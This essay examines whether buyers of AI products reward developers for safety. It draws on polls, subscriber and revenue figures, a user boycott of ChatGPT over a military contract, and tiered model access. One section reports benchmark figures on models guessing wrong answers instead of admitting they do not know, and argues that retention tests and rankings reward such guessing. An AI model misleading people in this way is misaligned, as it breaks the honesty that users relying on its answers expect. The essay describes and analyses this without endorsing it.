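Many more people express general concern about AI than pay for safety. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, reported by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure cannot be turned into a valuation, because respondents could express concern without facing a price for reducing the danger. The poll also included people who have never used a chatbot, whose opinions a developer cannot learn from its sales.

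Even very worried customers have little reason to pay for protection they would get anyway. The 73% is therefore consistent with the low take-up of paid privacy plans, and neither shows that people are insincere. A better question, similar to a referendum, would be whether people would accept a tax of a given amount if everyone else paid it too and the risk fell by a given amount. The answers would have to come from the whole population and would measure the benefit to the public, which is separate from what buyers would pay for their own use of the product.

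People would probably find such a question very hard. Australian households, who can picture both three-hour and 12-hour power cuts, wanted roughly twice as much extra compensation for the longer ones. Few people could say how much more they would pay to remove a yearly risk of one in 10,000 than a yearly risk of one in a million.

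## What AI buyers and developers are observed to do

The surveys don't settle whether the AI users closest to leaving care more or less about safety than other users do. What people and businesses buy gives some further clues, starting with who pays for AI and how.

### Free users, subscribers and businesses

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists in December that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one user in twelve. OpenAI did not disclose how many of these subscribers were on business plans. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews, reports that in February ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than nine million paying business users.

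By August, advertisements in ChatGPT were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also reports more than a billion weekly users. That is about $1 a year per user, compared with $240 from a subscriber to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Losing one such subscriber therefore reduces OpenAI's revenue about as much as losing 240 free users. Free users also cost money to serve, so losing some of them could raise its profit, unless they would have subscribed later.

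The marginal users who matter most to OpenAI's consumer revenue are probably those deciding whether to start or stop paying. Their alternative is often the free version of ChatGPT. If a safety feature is in both versions and is worth the same to them in each, it doesn't affect that decision, and OpenAI cannot charge for it. The feature can benefit OpenAI only by keeping people from leaving ChatGPT altogether or by attracting new users.

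Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, according to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, as reported in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80% came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year in April. Anthropic's costs resemble those of the software company that pays for quality up front. In the same six months, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on running models for customers.

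When customers pay by use, even a company that could hardly work without Claude, Anthropic's model, has some tasks that are barely worth sending to it. Suppose an insurer pays 50 cents a task. Each month it uses a model to check 10,000 claims, which is worth 70 cents a claim, and to summarise 10,000 emails, which is worth 50 cents an email. A more reliable model would be worth another 20 cents on each claim and 2 cents on each email, or $2,200 a month. But the developer can raise its price by only 2 cents before the insurer stops sending emails, so it collects only $400 more a month. The developer could earn more by selling a cheap model for emails and an expensive one for claims, and developers do sell models at different prices.

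The insurer may also have work it does not yet give the model, such as paying claims without human review. If distrust is the only obstacle, a more reliable model would bring the developer a lot of new business. The marginal task would then be one where mistakes are costly, and the developer would have a strong reason to prevent them. Anthropic's revenue figures cannot show which kind of task is more common.

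### How far the market is from monopoly

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from more than half at the start of 2026 to 46.4% on May 31 (Pearl 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*). Consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, according to Hale (2026) in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. By comparison, Google's share of general search was 89.2% in the case in which a court found it to be a monopolist.

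Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, under contracts that let business customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic earned more than that in the third quarter alone, $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Customers also change models quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, notes that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, although customers who upgrade from one Claude model to the next have not changed developer.

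Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment and no right to cancel. A customer that signs becomes inframarginal until the contract ends. If quality falls before then, Anthropic loses only what that customer would have spent above the minimum.

Zou's survey found that some people use several assistants. They can send each question to whichever model they prefer, so a developer can lose part of their business without losing them as users. Overlapping use also makes market shares harder to interpret, because the same person may count as a user of both ChatGPT and Gemini.

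With rivals this close, the argument about a single seller does not apply directly, because buyers who might switch to a competitor are also marginal. They could push quality too high, as viewers tempted by satellite seem to have done in the cable market. This could happen with the speed or coding ability of AI models, which a customer can compare in an afternoon. It is less likely with protection against rare failures, because someone who tries two chatbots side by side will probably never see such a failure. Competition could therefore raise the quality that buyers can see and leave safety too low.

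### The boycott of ChatGPT

Anthropic lost a contract with the US Defense Department on Friday, February 27, 2026, after refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took its place in a deal worth up to $200 million, and that some users responded with a boycott. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday. By Monday it led on all phone systems, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

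The best measurements come from Sensor Tower's own analyst, Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| People deleting ChatGPT in the US, February 28 | up 295% on the day before |
| Average daily deletions of ChatGPT, February 28 to March 3 | up 200% on the previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT's daily users in the US | down 2% on the previous week |
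| Claude's US downloads, February 27 and 28 | up 37%, then another 51% |
| Claude's daily users in the US, February 27 to March 1 | up 12%, then 5%, then 8% |
| Claude's in-app subscription revenue, February 27 and 28 | up 28%, then another 25% |

The 295% is an increase in the number of people deleting the app, who could still be a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 normally deleted ChatGPT each day, tripling that rate for four days would remove an extra eight users in 1,000, or 0.8%.

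Claude's growth suggests an even smaller movement. Its daily US users rose by about 27% over the three days, and Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If the ratio was similar for daily US users, ChatGPT would have lost less than half a percent of its audience even if every additional Claude user had left ChatGPT. Some of them probably kept both apps.

Not all of Claude's rise was due to the boycott. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US store on January 28 and had climbed most of the way to the top by February 22, before OpenAI announced its deal. US downloads of Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, also rose, by 9%, around the time of the deal.

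Lee's data end on March 3, when deletions were still rising. Later figures contain no obvious sign of lasting damage to ChatGPT. It grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February to about 1.2 billion in December, and from about 59 million paying users, individual and business, to more than 100 million. It might have grown faster without the boycott. Its share of users had dropped below half by May, but Gemini's growth explains that at least as well as the boycott does.

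Many of the people who deleted ChatGPT were probably light users. Deletions tripled while the number of daily users barely changed, as one would expect if most of those leaving seldom opened the app. Someone who uses it once a week adds only a seventh as much to the average daily count as someone who uses it every day. However, the count would also have barely changed if very few people left, regardless of how often they used the app.

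Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 60% in two days, which Lee takes as a sign that some of its new users were committed. The new subscribers may have included people who had been paying for ChatGPT, or people who already used Claude for free and subscribed to show support. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memory from another chatbot, which is most useful to people who have used that chatbot for a long time.

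A small share of subscribers could have made the deal unprofitable by cancelling. If about 830,000 people paying $240 a year had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost as much revenue in a year as the whole contract could bring in. That was less than 2% of its individual subscribers at the time. Lee's data do not show how many people cancelled.

The people who left were protesting the company's conduct, since the deal did not make ChatGPT less safe for them to use. The boycott shows that some users will act on possible harm to others, with nothing to gain themselves, when the news is dramatic and a good alternative is free. Users would have much less chance to react if a developer cut its testing budget without telling the public.

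### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Defense Department left Anthropic for the opposite reason. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) attributes the break to Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These limits mainly protect people other than the customer, and this customer would have paid to have them removed. The contract was worth at most about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could drive away other customers.

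The department took much longer to leave than the owner of a phone did. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the department was preparing to move the last of its classified work off Anthropic's models by October. October was about seven months after the break. Classified systems are probably slower to change than ordinary business software, but a customer that has built a model into its work may be far from the margin even when its contract lets it leave at once.

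Businesses may also object to how a developer handles their data. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. Mowshowitz mentions data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model as one cause, alongside unpopular versions of its Opus model and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Because these happened at once, the slowdown cannot show how much customers cared about any one of them.

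### Guessing and hacking

Two measurements show what developers give up when they make a model more cautious. The first, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, concerns guessing. Of the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly, it is the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The figures come from the firm's reviews *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

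| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A lower rate of guessing is not better for everyone. A model that knows the answer to 80 questions in 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest would give 20 more correct answers, and about seven more wrong ones, than a model that knows 60 and guesses on 11% of the rest. Someone doing a crossword would prefer the first model, while a pharmacist might well prefer the second.

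Users notice immediately when a model refuses or says it doesn't know, so retention tests would tend to reward guessing. Professionals who rely on a model every day have more to lose from errors and are more likely to find them. If these professionals are also the committed users, a developer that designs for its hesitant users will let its models guess too much.

The four rates do not confirm this, because buyers are only one possible cause. OpenAI and Google both sell to the general public, yet their models' rates are far apart, and Google's two models also differ from each other. Training may explain much of the gap. If a developer rewards a model for correct answers and does not penalise wrong ones, the model learns to guess. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second overall despite its high rate, so a developer that competes for such rankings may have little reason to reduce guessing.

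The second measurement concerns hacking. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

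Moonshot made this change even though hardly any ordinary customer would notice it. Security professionals who test their employers' systems might notice it, but only as a drawback. The benefit goes to potential victims of attacks, most of whom have never used Kimi. Both the marginal buyer's and the average buyer's valuations of the change are therefore close to zero or negative.

Moonshot may have wanted to prevent harm, to avoid trouble with regulators in China or abroad, or to reassure business customers who worry about a supplier's reputation. Its plan to let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also matters. It released them on November 4. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a dangerous request or close an account, but it can't do either for copies people have downloaded, so it has to make any changes before release.

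### Who gets which model

A developer that keeps control of its model can give different customers different versions. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model's hacking ability had increased sharply. Anthropic gave them access to help them secure their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

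Tiers usually separate buyers by how much they will pay. With its Mythos model, Anthropic instead separated organisations by whether it trusted them with hacking tools, and for two months it turned away customers who would have paid. The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. But a limited release also saves computing power, and reports that a model is too dangerous to sell are good publicity.

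Cost explains some restrictions that could look like caution. OpenAI launched Dots, agents that can send emails and make purchases for a user, only for subscribers paying $100 a month, and extended them to the $20 plan in December. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that OpenAI has since made them cheaper to run. Restricting Dots therefore saved OpenAI money, whereas the theory of tiers for digital products assumes that withholding a feature saves the seller nothing. OpenAI also says it worked with its $100 subscribers to make Dots more reliable. Its keenest users therefore met the early failures, and their complaints could help improve the product for everyone else in a way that a count of cancelled subscriptions would not have.

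Only some kinds of safety can vary in this way.

| Measure | Can it differ by customer? | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Not training on a customer's conversations | Yes | The customer |
| Less guessing | Partly, through the choice of model | The customer |
| Refusing or rerouting dangerous requests | Yes | Other people |
| Limits on military use or surveillance | Yes, by contract | Other people |
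| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Only by training separate models | Other people |
| Preventing theft of the model | No | Everyone |
| Testing a model before using it inside the company | No | Everyone |

Tiers can reduce the Spence distortion when a measure protects the customer. A hospital can pay extra for stricter privacy, and the developer does not have to persuade hesitant subscribers to pay for it too. This works only for protections the developer can withhold from people who do not pay.

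Tiers are less useful for preventing misuse. If a developer blocked dangerous requests from its business customers but not from free users, criminals would open free accounts. Other people's safety depends on the tier with the weakest safeguards that a criminal can reach, which may belong to another developer. Looser rules for some customers make sense only if the developer checks who they are, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

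The last two measures apply to a developer as a whole. If thieves steal a model or it causes damage during testing, the harm doesn't depend on which plan a customer bought. No customer can buy more of this protection than the others get, so it has the same problem as the safety feature that free and paying ChatGPT users share.

### Motives that sales cannot reveal

Developers sometimes make sacrifices for safety that no customer seems to have asked for. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. Any of several motives could explain the delay. OpenAI may have thought that an unsafe model would lose it customers, it may have feared lawsuits or new regulation, or its staff may have believed that releasing the model was wrong.

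Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of its directors. Under these rules, Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's terms even if it expected to lose money. But the refusal brought it new subscribers within days, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same if it had foreseen the reaction.

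Isolating the effect of demand would require a case where buyers' wishes changed while the law, the developer's reputation and its leadership stayed the same. The boycott partly fits, because users' opinion of OpenAI changed over a weekend, but OpenAI's reputation changed at the same time.

Developers' explanations do not settle the question either, because they depend on the audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has good reason to do that, but it has equally good reason to emphasise its sacrifices when talking to regulators or to customers who have just left a rival.
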